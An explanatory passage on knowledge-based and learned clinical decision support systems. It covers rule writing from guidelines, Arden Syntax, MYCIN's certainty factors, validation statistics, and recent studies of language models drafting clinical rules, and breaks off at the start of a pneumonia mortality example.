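# Knowledge-based and learned clinical decision support, and how each can be validated

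## Two kinds of clinical decision support and the terms used to test them

Clinical decision support (CDS) software uses a patient's data to advise a clinician about that patient. The advice may be a warning, a list of possible diagnoses or a number for the risk of some event. It usually appears inside the electronic health record, the program in which hospital staff write their notes and order drugs and tests. The textbook *Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Berner, 2016) also requires that the advice reach the clinician while they are making the decision. This excludes software that analyses last year's records for the finance department, although vendors often advertise such products as "decision support" too.

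The drug-interaction alert is an everyday example. A doctor orders aspirin for a patient who already takes warfarin, a blood thinner. The software compares the new order with the patient's current drugs, finds the pair in a database of harmful combinations, and shows a warning about bleeding before the order goes through. People compiled that database from medical knowledge about the drugs. Sutton, Pincock and colleagues (2020), in *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, count these alerts among the most widespread kinds of decision support. By 2013, 74% of American physicians had software that warned of interactions or contraindications, according to US government figures that Berner cites.

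A sepsis risk score can instead be learned from data. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail, and early treatment matters. The software combines a hospital patient's pulse, temperature, blood pressure and laboratory results into a single number, and alerts a nurse or doctor when it crosses a threshold. Some sepsis checklists use cut-offs that experts picked by hand, but for a learned score, an algorithm uses the records of earlier patients, some of whom developed sepsis, to work out how much a pulse of 115, for example, should add to the risk.

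### Written rules and fitted patterns

Researchers call the drug alert *knowledge-based* and the sepsis score *non-knowledge-based*. Sutton and colleagues describe a knowledge-based system as one in which people write IF-THEN rules, and the software fetches a patient's data and checks it against those rules. In a non-knowledge-based system, machine learning or statistical pattern recognition replaces the written rules.

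Most CDS systems have three parts. The knowledge base stores rules and facts. Berner gives the example of a rule against duplicate testing: if a doctor orders a blood test whose result changes slowly, and the patient had the same test within the previous 48 hours, then alert the doctor. The inference engine is the program that applies the rules and facts to one patient's data. The third part is a way to get data in and advice out. Sutton and colleagues show the same three parts for both kinds of system, but in learned systems a fitted algorithm and its data take the place of the written rules. The two kinds can look identical to the clinician, since both end in an alert on a screen.

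Learned systems also depend on medical judgement, so the name "non-knowledge-based" is misleading. For the sepsis score, people chose which hospitals and years of records to train it on. They also chose the label, which is the recorded outcome that the model learns to predict. No single blood test settles whether a patient has sepsis, so the label might be a billing code, or a doctor's order for antibiotics combined with signs of a failing organ. Those choices pick out different patients, and a model trained on billing codes learns to predict billing codes. Finally, people set the threshold for an alert by deciding how many false alarms to accept for each case caught early.

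People did not write the link between the data and the risk, so a more exact name is *learned system*. This means a CDS system whose link from data to advice comes from fitting a model to examples. *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* (2025) points out that a knowledge-based system can be no better than its experts' knowledge, while a learned system depends on the quality, completeness and relevance of its data. The article also describes learned systems as continuously adapting to new data. Some do, but the definition doesn't require it, and developers can choose to freeze a model when they release it.

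Grob, Jenders and colleagues (2024), in *Integrated Perspectives on Clinical Decision Support*, prefer to divide the field by direction of reasoning. Deductive systems apply accepted knowledge to a patient, while inductive systems infer associations from many examples. They list five sources of knowledge for CDS: annotated images, structured patient records, published texts, knowledge that experts formalise by hand, and the huge text collections used to train language models. They class only the hand-formalised knowledge as deductive. This division is nearly the same as the one between knowledge-based and learned systems, but its labels are better and it treats learned systems as containing knowledge of some sort.

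### Cases on the border

Many systems combine expert knowledge with learned models (*Artificial intelligence-based clinical decision support in modern medical physics*, 2020), and some are hard to classify as either kind.

Some clinical guidelines include a risk score derived from patient data. Researchers follow a few thousand patients, fit a statistical model, round its weights to whole points and publish a table of points that a doctor can add up on paper. A guideline committee then copies the table and adds a rule, such as "offer treatment at two points or more". Is software that applies the table and the rule knowledge-based?

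Authors disagree about how to classify even a score as familiar as CHA2DS2-VASc, which adds up points for age, sex and conditions such as diabetes and high blood pressure to estimate the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat. Exmann, Hiltunen and colleagues (2026), in *Uptake of Clinical Decision Support Systems Among Health Care Professionals*, use it as their example of a non-knowledge-based system. *Interval Coded Scoring* (2018) discusses it under the heading "Knowledge-based decision support", alongside the old expert systems. Both classifications are reasonable, because the score is a short list of simple conditions that anyone can read, but the risk that goes with each total comes from observing patients. Experts also helped choose the points, which makes the score harder to classify. If systems are classified by where the link from data to advice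 came from, then fitted weights are a learned component even when they are printed, and a committee's treatment threshold is a written rule applied on top of them.

How simple scores are classified affects the field's statistics. Exmann and colleagues asked 151 professionals who care for older people in seven countries which tools they used, and classed 71 of the 105 usable answers (68%) as knowledge-based. The share would have been higher if they had included simple scores. Their sample was also small and hand-picked, with about 20 people per country. Bayor, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Clinical Decision Support Systems (CDSS)*, use an even broader definition of CDS that includes paper guidelines, and they list "rule-based", "knowledge-based" and "AI-enabled" as separate examples of underlying technology.

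Probabilities also cause trouble, because they make hand-written knowledge look like statistics. DXplain, a program from Massachusetts General Hospital, takes a patient's signs, symptoms and laboratory results and returns a ranked list of diagnoses. According to Coiera (2003), in a textbook chapter also called *Clinical Decision Support Systems*, it holds "crude probabilities" that connect more than 4,500 findings with over 2,000 diseases. People set those numbers, so DXplain is a knowledge-based system even though it uses probabilities. Conversely, Coiera describes programs that learn IF-THEN rules from a set of cases for an expert system to use.

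An older program sits almost exactly on the line. Warner, Toronto and colleagues, in *A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis* (1961), built it to diagnose congenital heart disease. Its core was a table with 33 rows (32 conditions, plus "normal") and 50 columns of findings, and each cell held the probability of a finding in a patient with that condition. For a patient with findings x₁ to xₙ, the program computed the probability of each disease y by Bayes' rule:

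P(y | x₁, …, xₙ) = P(y) × P(x₁ | y) × … × P(xₙ | y) ÷ (the sum of the same product over all the diseases)

P(y) is how common the disease is among the clinic's patients. For an absent finding, the product uses 1 minus the finding's probability. In the paper's toy example, disease A accounts for 23% of patients and disease B for 77%, and the patient has two of three possible findings. The product is 0.23 × 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.6, or about 0.004, for A and 0.77 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.5, or about 0.246, for B. The probability of B is therefore about 98%.

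Warner and colleagues took the numbers in the real table from published data, the records of 1,035 patients referred to their laboratory and, for rare defects, their own estimates based on how the defect affects the body. The table was thus partly learned and partly written. They also planned to have the computer recalculate the whole table once enough cases had accumulated. That would have turned the program into a learned system without changing its arithmetic, so which kind a system is depends on where its contents came from rather than on the form of the software.

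The newest complication is the large language model (LLM), a learned system that is trained on very large amounts of text and produces text in reply to a prompt, but that developers can also connect to a guideline. Vollmer, Schorn and colleagues did this with the 156-page German guideline on cancer of the mouth in *A Self-Controlled Benchmark of Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Large Language Models* (2026). Their software split the guideline into passages of about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words) and added the five that best matched each question to the model's prompt. Across five models and 50 questions, the share of answers with invented or false content fell from 42% to 4%.

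Those verdicts came from another language model, which was not told which answers had the guideline behind them. The human experts could tell the two sets of answers apart 98.5% of the time, so their ratings were not blind. Only five of the 50 questions were case vignettes, so this was mostly a test of looking things up. Still, the example shows how a knowledge base written by people can be combined with a learned step from passage to answer. The remaining 4% shows that a sound guideline does not guarantee a correct interpretation.

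### Dates

Rule-based and statistical decision support developed over the same decades. Ledley and Lusted's *Reasoning foundations of medical diagnosis* (1959) combined logic and probability in a single scheme. As Fieschi and Gouvernet (1999) summarise it in *Reasoning Foundations of Medical Diagnosis Revisited*, the scheme uses logic to list the possible diagnoses, Bayes' rule to rank them, and a calculation of expected benefit to choose the action. The heart-disease program followed in 1961. In *Evaluation of a Computer Program for Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease*, Toronto, Veasy and Warner (1963) call this program, their own, the first use of an explicit probability theory in diagnosis. A statistical program for abdominal pain came in 1972, and MYCIN, a rule-based adviser on treating infections, in the same decade. PUFF, an expert system that interprets lung-function tests, went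 into routine use in San Francisco in 1977, and HELP, a hospital information system with built-in alerts, in 1980. Fieschi and Gouvernet write that from about 1975 to 1985, artificial intelligence research in medicine largely set aside numerical methods in favour of symbolic ones. A 1984 definition that Coiera quotes separates medical AI from "purely statistical and probabilistic methods", which is close to the opposite of current usage. By 1991 there was a neural network for diagnosing heart attacks. Of the AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration authorised in 2022, 87% were for radiology, according to figures in Grob and colleagues. LLMs have since been added to these methods, but written rules are still in use, and *Computerized decision support for antimicrobial prescribing* still counted expert systems as the majority in 2025.

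### Built as specified, and right

Testing either kind of system involves *verification*, which checks that the developers built what they specified, and *validation*, which checks that what they specified is right, meaning that the advice is medically correct and does some good. Berner calls both "validation" but still separates them, treating whether a rule fires when it should as a programming issue and whether it is a good rule as a knowledge engineering issue.

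Verifying the drug alert is fairly mechanical. Testers enter made-up patients who take warfarin, aspirin, both or neither, and check which ones trigger the warning. They also try brand names and prescriptions that ended last month. These tests don't show whether the combination harms people often enough to justify an interruption, or whether the database is five years out of date, which are questions for validation.

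For the sepsis score, there is less to verify. Testers can check that the installed program gives the same number as the model its developers fitted, that it reads laboratory values in the right units, and that it does not treat a missing result as zero. Errors of this kind do happen. But the specification is whatever the fitting procedure produced, and it contains no statement of which patients should get an alert, so testing the score depends almost entirely on validation.

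Warner and colleagues made a similar distinction in their own program. They argued that any test of its predictions tested the table, not the equation, because the equation follows from the definition of conditional probability. But multiplying the probabilities together is correct only if the findings are independent of one another within each disease. For this reason, they left out clubbing of the fingers as a separate finding. It occurs in the same patients as severe cyanosis (blue skin from lack of oxygen), so counting both would have exaggerated the evidence. Checking the code cannot show whether the remaining 50 findings were independent enough, because that depends on the patients.

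Correct advice can also fail to help. Berner reports a study of computerised guidelines in 31 English general practices. The software brought up the guideline at the right moments, but clinicians did not go past its first page, and patients' health changed little.

### The statistics

Most test statistics come from comparing a system's alerts with what the patients turned out to have. *Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the system flags. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who have the condition. A nurse or doctor who sees an alert does not yet know whether the patient has the condition, and positive predictive value estimates how likely that is. Sensitivity and specificity instead describe how often the system is right among patients whose true state is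 already known.

These can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose a sepsis score has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and two hospitals each run it on 1,000 patients. Of these patients, 50 in hospital A and 10 in hospital B have sepsis.

| | Hospital A (50 ill) | Hospital B (10 ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill and flagged | 40 | 8 |
| Ill and missed | 10 | 2 |
| Well but flagged | 95 | 99 |
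| Well and not flagged | 855 | 891 |
| Positive predictive value | 40 of 135 = 30% | 8 of 107 = 7% |

The software is the same, and so are its sensitivity and specificity. Yet in hospital A roughly one alert in three is real, and in hospital B one in thirteen. The reason is that well patients vastly outnumber ill ones, so 10% of the well is a large number of people. In general:

Positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

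where prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. This is the heart-disease formula again, with "ill" and "well" as the two diseases and the alert as the only finding. Warner and colleagues warned that the frequency of each disease may vary from one population to the next, while the probability of a finding within a disease should stay constant. Even that is optimistic. If hospital B's patients arrive at an earlier and milder stage of sepsis, the score will probably miss more of them, and its sensitivity will fall as well.

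Overall accuracy hides all this, because a program that never gave an alert would still be right about 95% of the patients in hospital A. These statistics also apply to written rules. Sutton and colleagues pass on expert advice to test such rules for both positive predictive value and negative predictive value, which is the share of unflagged patients who are well.

Sensitivity and specificity both depend on the threshold. Lowering it makes the sepsis score flag more ill patients, but also more well ones. To judge a score without choosing a threshold, researchers use the *AUROC*, short for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every possible threshold. The area under it equals the chance that a randomly chosen ill patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen well one. If two ill patients score 0.8 and 0.4,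 and three well patients score 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1, the ill patient has the higher score in five of the six possible ill-well pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A drug alert that either fires or does not has no threshold to vary, so its sensitivity and specificity describe it completely.

The AUROC compares ill patients with well ones, so it doesn't depend on the proportion of patients who are ill. Hospitals A and B could report the same excellent AUROC while their nurses had very different experiences of the alerts. The AUROC also depends only on the ranking of the scores, not their size. Halving all five scores in the example leaves the ranking unchanged, so the AUROC is still 0.83. But if the original scores were accurate risks, the screen would now show 20% for a patient whose real risk is 40%.

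The halving destroys *calibration*, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a score is well calibrated, about 20 of every 100 patients with a predicted risk of 20% should turn out to have the condition. Calibration matters most when a doctor treats above a certain level of risk and waits below it. A score calibrated in one hospital often doesn't stay calibrated in another. Because sepsis is rarer in hospital B than in hospital A, a score calibrated in A will tend to overstate the risk in B, unless its inputs capture the reason for the difference.

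All these figures depend on which patients are included in the test. In *internal validation*, the patients come from the same source as those whose records trained the model. Developers either set some records aside before fitting the model or fit it repeatedly, leaving out a different portion each time. This can reveal that a model has learned chance patterns in its training cases, but not that it relies on a habit shared across the hospital. For example, if doctors there measure lactate, a blood marker of sepsis, only when they already suspect sepsis, then the presence of a lactate result predicts sepsis in the held-back records as well as in the training records.

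*External validation* tests the system on patients from a place or period not used to build it. Patients from a later year at the same hospital qualify, but another hospital is a harder test because its laboratories and practices differ. Systems based on written rules also need external validation. Berner notes that a system that flags abnormal laboratory results relies on certain normal values, which may differ from those used at the hospital that installs it. Rules that clinicians wrote for their own hospital also call for caution elsewhere.

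## How guidelines become rules, and what reading the rules can check

Most knowledge-based systems start from an existing document. *The Application of Knowledge-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Gholamzadeh, Abtahi and Safdari, 2023) reviewed 38 such systems for chronic disease. Of these, 25 took their content from standard guidelines, eight from clinical protocols, and only two from expert knowledge alone. The developers used 13 different methods to turn this content into a form a computer could run. With any of these methods, someone has to translate sentences written for doctors into conditions a program can test, which adds a good deal of medical judgement to the system.

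### From a sentence to a rule

NICE, which publishes national guidelines for England and Wales, recommends that doctors consider an urgent CT scan, within two weeks, to check for pancreatic cancer in anyone aged 60 or over who has lost weight and also has diarrhoea, constipation, nausea, vomiting, back pain, abdominal pain or new-onset diabetes. If CT is not available, doctors can use an urgent ultrasound instead.

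The first step is to pick out the recommendations that can become rules. Gupta, Prociuk and colleagues (2026), in *Automatic Conversion of NICE Guidelines to an Executable Computational Model*, quote a recommendation that every cancer alliance should have rapid access to PET-CT scanning. It can't become a rule because it doesn't concern a particular patient, so a program has nothing to test. The pancreatic recommendation can become a rule because it contains a population, a condition and an action. The software in *MedGuideX* (2026) looks for these in each guideline passage, along with any exceptions and the grade of evidence, and discards passages that don't yield a rule.

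The team must also define the recommendation's vague terms. An age of 60 needs no interpretation, but the recommendation doesn't specify how much weight a patient must lose, or over what period, so doctors have to judge. If a patient weighed 80 kg in January and 75 kg in June, a fall of about 6%, a team that sets the cut-off at 5% will flag this patient and a team that sets it at 10% won't. The recommendation doesn't give a time limit for "new-onset" diabetes or back pain either, so the team must set those too, unless the software is to count a complaint of back pain from 2019. Each choice changes who gets a scan.

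Each term must also correspond to something in the patient's record. Diabetes might appear there as a diagnosis code, a blood sugar result or a prescription for metformin, and these won't pick out the same patients. Constipation may appear only in the doctor's typed notes, which an ordinary rule cannot process. Eapen, Adaramewa and Li (2026), in *LLM-in-the-Loop execution of clinical quality language*, modified a rule engine to send such notes to an LLM with a yes-or-no question. In a feasibility test, one model answered correctly 72% of the time and another 93%. Even a correct rule that relied on the weaker model would be given the wrong answer in more than a quarter of cases.

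The finished rule might look like this, with illustrative cut-offs and time limits:

```
IF    age is 60 or over
AND   latest weight is at least 5% below the highest
      weight of the past 12 months
AND   at least one of these is true:
        - a code for diarrhoea, constipation, nausea,
          vomiting, back pain or abdominal pain
          in the past 3 months
        - a first diabetes code in the past 12 months
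AND   no abdominal CT scan in the past 3 months
AND   no existing diagnosis of pancreatic cancer
THEN  advise: consider CT within 2 weeks
      (ultrasound if CT is not available)
```

The last two conditions are exceptions missing from the NICE sentence. No doctor would need them, but without them the software would keep recommending a scan to people who had just had one.

The rule also needs a trigger, the event that makes the software run it. If the trigger is a new weight measurement, the software will miss a patient whose weight went into the record last month and whose back pain started today. Columbia-Presbyterian Medical Center in New York dealt with this problem by writing several rules for one danger. Digoxin, a heart drug, can cause dangerous heart rhythms in patients with low potassium. One rule ran when a doctor ordered digoxin, another when a potassium result arrived, and a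 third when the laboratory reported a patient's blood digoxin level.

Hospitals that buy rules still have to do some of this work. *The Effect of Automated Alerts on Provider Ordering Behavior* describes how Denver Health took commercial rules, kept those that suited outpatients and modified them to meet local needs. Other teams write their own rules, but first put each one on a standard form. *Transforming evidence-based clinical guidelines into implementable clinical decision support services* covers rules for patients with several chronic diseases. Each rule has a context, a purpose, a triggering condition and an identifier, such as "Hypertension 1", that links it to a section of the guideline.

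### A rule in Arden Syntax

Arden Syntax is a standard language for rules of this kind. Columbia-Presbyterian and IBM developed it between 1989 and 1993. Its unit is the Medical Logic Module, a text file with the logic for one decision. *Knowledge-Based Query Construction Using the CDSS Knowledge Base for Efficient Evidence Retrieval* sets out the three main parts of a module: "maintenance" for version control, "library" for purpose and citations, and "knowledge" for the rule itself. Each part consists of named slots. A published sample module from La Trobe University in Australia, whose purpose is to warn of low diastolic blood pressure (the lower of the two readings), fills them like this:

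| Slot | What belongs there | Content in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| date | Last change | 2 June 2013 |
| validation | Approval status | Testing |
| citations | Supporting literature | Empty |
| data | Items to read from the record | Latest diastolic pressure; a threshold of 60 |
| evoke | Trigger | A null event, so nothing in the record starts it |
| logic | Conditions | True if the pressure is 60 or more, otherwise false |
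| action | What to do if the logic is true | Write that the pressure is too low |

The comparison is backwards, so this module would warn of low pressure in every patient with a reading of 60 or more and do nothing at 45. It is only a teaching example, and its validation slot marks it as unfinished. The great advantage of written rules is that anyone who reads the logic and action slots together can find such a mistake in a minute, without testing the module on patients.

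A hospital that adopts a module from another hospital has to rewrite the database query in its data slot, because Arden Syntax has no standard names for the items in a patient record. Each hospital's query goes inside curly braces, so users call this the curly braces problem. Arden Syntax also covers only single decisions. *Evaluation of PROforma as a language for implementing medical guidelines* lists six other languages, including PROforma and GLIF, that can describe months of treatment as a plan whose decisions and actions run in sequence or in parallel.

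### Chaining rules forwards and backwards

The conclusion of one rule is often a condition of another, and the inference engine has to connect them. Heckerman, in *The Certainty-Factor Model* (1992), gives a miniature example for chest pain:

- If the patient grimaces, then the patient has chest pain.
- If the patient clutches their throat, then the patient is short of breath.
- If the patient has chest pain and is short of breath, then the patient is having a heart attack.

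A forward-chaining engine starts from the data. When someone enters that the patient is grimacing, the engine finds a rule with that condition and adds "chest pain" to its list of facts. When someone enters that the patient is clutching their throat, it adds "short of breath". Both conditions of the third rule are now met, so the engine adds "heart attack". It stops when no rule can add anything new.

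A backward-chaining engine starts from a possible conclusion. To check for a heart attack, it searches for rules that end in "heart attack" and finds the third rule. That rule needs chest pain, so the engine searches for rules that end in "chest pain" and finds the first rule. That rule needs "grimaces", which no rule ends in, so the engine prompts the user for it. If the answer rules out chest pain, the engine drops the heart attack rule without prompting the user about the throat.

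Forward chaining suits alerts, because laboratory results arrive whether or not anyone has a question. Backward chaining suits consultations, because the program requests only information relevant to its goal. MYCIN, a Stanford program, used backward chaining to identify the bacteria causing an infection and recommend antibiotics. The Garrison-Morton bibliography describes it as an early example of the method.

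### MYCIN's certainty factors

Few of MYCIN's rules held without exception, so its developers gave each one a *certainty factor*, a number from −1 to 1 that represents how far the evidence should shift belief in the rule's conclusion. The number is positive if the evidence supports the conclusion and negative if it counts against it.

When a rule's premise is uncertain, the engine multiplies the premise's factor by the rule's factor. If the premise has a factor of 0.8 and the rule has a factor of 0.7, the conclusion gets 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. If a rule has several conditions that must all hold, the engine uses the lowest of their factors. In Heckerman's example, the grimace supports chest pain at 0.7 and the clutched throat supports shortness of breath at 0.9. The heart attack rule requires both conditions and has a factor of 0.9, so heart attack gets 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63.

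Two rules can also support the same conclusion. For positive factors a and b, the formula is:

combined factor = a + b − (a × b)

Factors of 0.4 and 0.6 combine to 0.4 + 0.6 − (0.4 × 0.6) = 0.76. The total can approach 1 as evidence accumulates but never exceeds it, and the order of the rules doesn't affect the result.

Heckerman proved that the formula follows exactly from Bayes' rule if each factor stands for a *likelihood ratio*, the probability of a finding in patients with the disease divided by its probability in patients without it. For positive factors the ratio is 1 ÷ (1 − factor), so 0.4 becomes 1.67 and 0.6 becomes 2.5. Multiplying them gives 4.17, which converts back to 0.76. A factor of 0.76 therefore means that the odds of the disease go up about fourfold, not that the patient has a 76% chance of having it. The new probability depends on the starting one, so 1% becomes 4% and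 50% becomes 81%.

MYCIN's developers had not intended this reading. They tried Bayes' rule first but gradually rejected a purely probabilistic interpretation of their weights, as they recount in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. The new scheme was attractive partly because it seemed to avoid the assumption that findings are independent, which the statistical programs of the time needed. But Adams showed in *Probabilistic Reasoning and Certainty Factors* (1976) that much of the scheme amounts to ordinary probability theory with an independence assumption built in. Heckerman's earlier paper, *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (1985), added that the original definition of the factors contradicts the formulas MYCIN used to combine them.

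Heckerman also argued that certainty factors are worse than the method they replaced. MYCIN's formula and the heart-disease program of Warner and colleagues both require findings to be independent among patients with the same disease. MYCIN's formula also requires them to be independent among all patients without that disease. Those patients have a mixture of other diseases, each with its own cluster of findings, so this second requirement is almost impossible to meet when there are more than two possible diagnoses.

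The result is double counting, which Warner and colleagues had avoided by leaving clubbed fingers out of their table. If MYCIN had one rule for clubbing and another for cyanosis, each with a factor of 0.6, it would calculate a combined factor of 0.84 for the heart defect, even if the second finding added no information.

Chains of rules can also push belief in the wrong direction. In another of Heckerman's examples, a burglar alarm that goes off is strong evidence of a burglary (0.99), but an earthquake can also set it off (0.95). A man whose alarm may be ringing hears on the radio that there has been an earthquake. This should lower his belief in a burglary, because the earthquake explains the alarm. The rules instead raise it, because earthquake supports alarm and alarm supports burglary, which gives burglary a factor of about 0.94. The same error can occur with a fever or a raised white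 cell count, because many medical findings have more than one cause.

A specialist could therefore read every rule in such a system, agree with each number and still not know whether the total for a given patient made sense. MYCIN still did well against specialists, but establishing this required testing it on cases.

### What a reader can check

Reading works best for checking a rule's conditions and conclusions. A reader can first check where the rule came from, if its authors filled in the citations, and compare it with the guideline sentence to see whether anything is missing. The reader can then look for faults in how the rules fit together.

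*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) includes a list of rules short enough to check by reading. It sorts lung cancer patients into nine treatment scenarios, and the program applies the first rule that fits. Five of the rules are for cancer that has spread to distant organs. The first four of these have extra conditions, such as a driver mutation (a genetic change that fuels the tumour). The fifth has none, so it covers all remaining patients whose cancer has spread. If it were placed before the other four, they would be *unreachable*, meaning that no patient could ever get to them. The list has no gaps, because its final rule covers everyone still unsorted. However, a patient with a driver mutation who has already had treatment, but whose cancer has not progressed, doesn't fit the rule for later treatment and is placed in the scenario for first treatment, even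 though they have already been treated. Reading the list is enough to find this case, but an oncologist would have to judge whether it matters.

Larger rule sets need to be checked by computer. Three yes-or-no conditions give eight possible kinds of patient, few enough for a person to list and see which rules apply to each, but twenty conditions give over a million. In the early 1980s Suwa, Scott and Shortliffe wrote a program that tabulated these combinations for ONCOCIN, a system that advised on chemotherapy, and listed those where rules conflicted or no rule applied.

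Someone then has to interpret the list. NICE also recommends an urgent cancer referral for people aged 40 or over with jaundice. A 65-year-old with jaundice, weight loss and back pain fits both this rule and the CT rule, which a checking program would report as an overlap. It would also report a gap, because a 58-year-old with weight loss and back pain fits neither rule. The gap comes from NICE's age limit, so it isn't a coding mistake. A clinician has to decide whether the overlap is harmless or would put two competing instructions on the screen.

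### What a readable rule leaves out

A rule can match its guideline word for word and still rest on weak evidence. The American College of Cardiology (ACC) and the American Heart Association (AHA) grade the evidence behind their recommendations from A, which usually means several randomised trials, to C, which is mostly expert opinion. *Scientific Evidence Underlying the ACC/AHA Clinical Practice Guidelines* (Tricoci et al., 2009) reports that of 2,711 recommendations, 314 (12%) had grade A and 1,246 (46%) had grade C. *Levels of Evidence Supporting American College of Cardiology/American Heart Association and European Society of Cardiology Guidelines* (Fanaroff et al., 2019) repeated the count and found grade A evidence for 248 of 2,930 American recommendations (8.5%) and 484 of 3,399 European ones (14%).

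Cardiology has more large trials than most of medicine, so guidelines in other fields are unlikely to rest on much stronger evidence. A recommendation with a low grade can still be right. For example, nobody will run a trial that withholds defibrillation from patients in cardiac arrest. In software, however, a grade C rule fires exactly as a grade A rule does, and a reader can't tell them apart unless the rules include their grades.

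Rules also tend to omit their reasons. In *Notes on "Epistemology of a Rule-based Expert System"* (1993), William Clancey recalls writing an essay in April 1975, three months after joining the MYCIN project, on why one simple rule was so hard to understand. The rule excluded the antibiotic tetracycline for patients under 7. His full analysis, *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* (1983), explains that tetracycline binds to growing bone and teeth, that this permanently stains the teeth, and that people don't want stained teeth. A doctor who knows these reasons, which the rule doesn't state, can also see when to break it, for example if a child has a deadly infection that no other available drug will treat.

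Some conditions in MYCIN's rules had no medical meaning. A rule about meningitis in alcoholics first checks that the patient is over 17, so that the rule fails early for children and the program never asks whether a child is an alcoholic. This works only because a backward-chaining engine tests conditions in order, and nothing in the rule explains the purpose of the age check. Clancey concluded that the rules left out the facts that justify them, the strategy behind the order of questions, and the way the rules relate to one another.

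A doctor could ask why MYCIN needed a fact and see the rule it was working on. Such a trace accurately shows which rules fired and what data made them fire. This is very useful for finding a bad rule, but the trace omits the justification for each rule, which only the people who wrote the rule know. Arden Syntax has slots for purpose, explanation and citations where authors can record this justification, but the computer ignores those slots, so nothing ensures that they match the logic. A comment in the blood pressure module describes a threshold for height, presumably left over from another module.

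Finally, a reviewer can't tell from a rule's text how it will treat missing data. One NICE recommendation applies to people who have pancreatic abnormalities but no jaundice. The rule language that Gupta and colleagues used treats any fact absent from the record as false, so if a doctor forgets to record jaundice, the program treats the patient as not having it. The condition "not jaundice" looks correct when read, and the error appears only when the rule is run on an incomplete record.

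### Rules that language models draft

Writing rules by hand is slow and takes up clinicians' time, so several groups have tried using an LLM to write the first draft. Gupta and colleagues did this with NICE's guidelines on pancreatic and lung cancer, using Claude Opus 4.5, a model from late 2025. The model listed the medical terms in the text, then the relations between them, and then wrote the rules. Three clinicians compared each rule with its source.

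The draft for the pancreatic scan, which Gupta and colleagues print in full, reads well. It recommends an urgent CT scan if the patient is 60 or over, has weight loss and has at least one of the seven other problems. But it treats weight loss as a yes-or-no fact, without defining how much weight loss counts. It also omits the two-week limit and the ultrasound alternative. The fuller wording appears in the study's prompts, but the version of the guideline sentence printed beside the draft for the reviewers omits them too, so a reviewer who compared the two would have found nothing wrong.

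That sentence was also among the six worked examples in the prompts, all of which came from the pancreatic guideline, so the lung cancer guideline is a fairer test. The clinicians judged 54.8% of the lung cancer translations correct on average, and 58.2% when the model wrote the rules without the intermediate steps, a difference that could easily be chance. The most common fault was a missing detail, such as the word "urgent". The model rarely added content that was not in the guideline. It also had trouble with sequence, and when given a recommendation to offer a scan before draining the bile duct, it consistently failed to represent the drainage as a separate step.

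Omissions are hard to catch by reading a draft rule alone. A clinician would probably notice an invented drug, but a rule that omits "urgent" still makes sense, so the clinician can find the error only by comparing the rule with the source guideline.

In a different kind of test, clinicians wrote up 20 pancreatic cancer cases for the program to assess. On average, 89% of the program's recommendations for a patient were correct, and it made 77% of the recommendations it should have. Most of the errors came from the LLM's conversion of the patient's description into facts, rather than from the rules. The 20 cases used only about 64% of the rules, so the rest went untested.

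*Guideline2Graph* (Kilic, Gurbuz and colleagues, 2026) converted a whole prostate cancer guideline, including its tables and flowcharts, into a single decision graph. Of the links the method drew between steps, 69% were correct, and the method found 87.5% of the links in the reference version. Earlier methods scored 20% and 16% on the same two measures. The test covered only one guideline.

Sivasothy, Bingham and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models and conditional rules in clinical decision support systems*, asked models to write rules for sorting COVID-19 patients by urgency. They gave the models a list of variables, such as temperature and oxygen level, but no guideline. They then compared the models' rules with 41 rules that experienced clinicians had written for a working system. Over 3,277 assessments of 109 patients, average agreement ranged from 32% to 82%, depending on the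 model and the style of prompt. Results also varied when the same prompt was repeated. One combination of model and prompt style produced rules that agreed with the clinicians' rules 2% of the time on one run and 85% on another. Unlike the clinicians' rules, the models' drafts did not rate incomplete records "uncertain". Most of these models are now well out of date, and agreement with another rule set doesn't show that the rules are right about patients. The variation between runs still matters, because reviewing one draft provides no assurance about the next.

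There is less evidence on the newest models. Lu and colleagues had GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 write the code for their lung cancer rules, then corrected it with automatic checks and their own review, but they don't report how many errors they found. Given the finished rules and the same patient data, an ordinary program chose the same scenario as the treating clinician's plan in 79.9% of cases, while an LLM applying the rules from its prompt did so in at most 59.5%. The LLMs tested were small, so a leading model might well close some of the gap.

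In another experiment, Lu and colleagues changed only how they supplied the patient's details to the rules. The rules' recommendations matched the clinicians' plans in 67.0% of cases when an LLM filled in a structured form and a calculator worked out the cancer's stage, but in 24.7% when the LLM wrote a free-text summary and estimated the stage itself.

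## How systems learn from patient records, and what inspecting the model can check

A learned system has no written rules to compare with a guideline, but a reviewer can check the documented choices its developers made before and after fitting the model. A pneumonia project from the 1990s is a good example, because its members published most of their steps and found something alarming in the results. They wanted to find patients whom doctors could safely treat at home, so *An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight ways of predicting who would die.

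### From patient records to a risk score

Developers first choose which patients' records the system will learn from. Cooper and colleagues used the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 American hospitals. They left out people with HIV, whose pneumonia has different causes and outcomes. The researchers wanted to predict who could stay at home, but everyone in the data had been admitted to hospital. They therefore had to assume that patients with a very low risk of dying in hospital would also have a very low risk at home. Randomly assigning patients to home or hospital could have tested this assumption, but the researchers considered it unethical because some severely ill patients would have been sent home.

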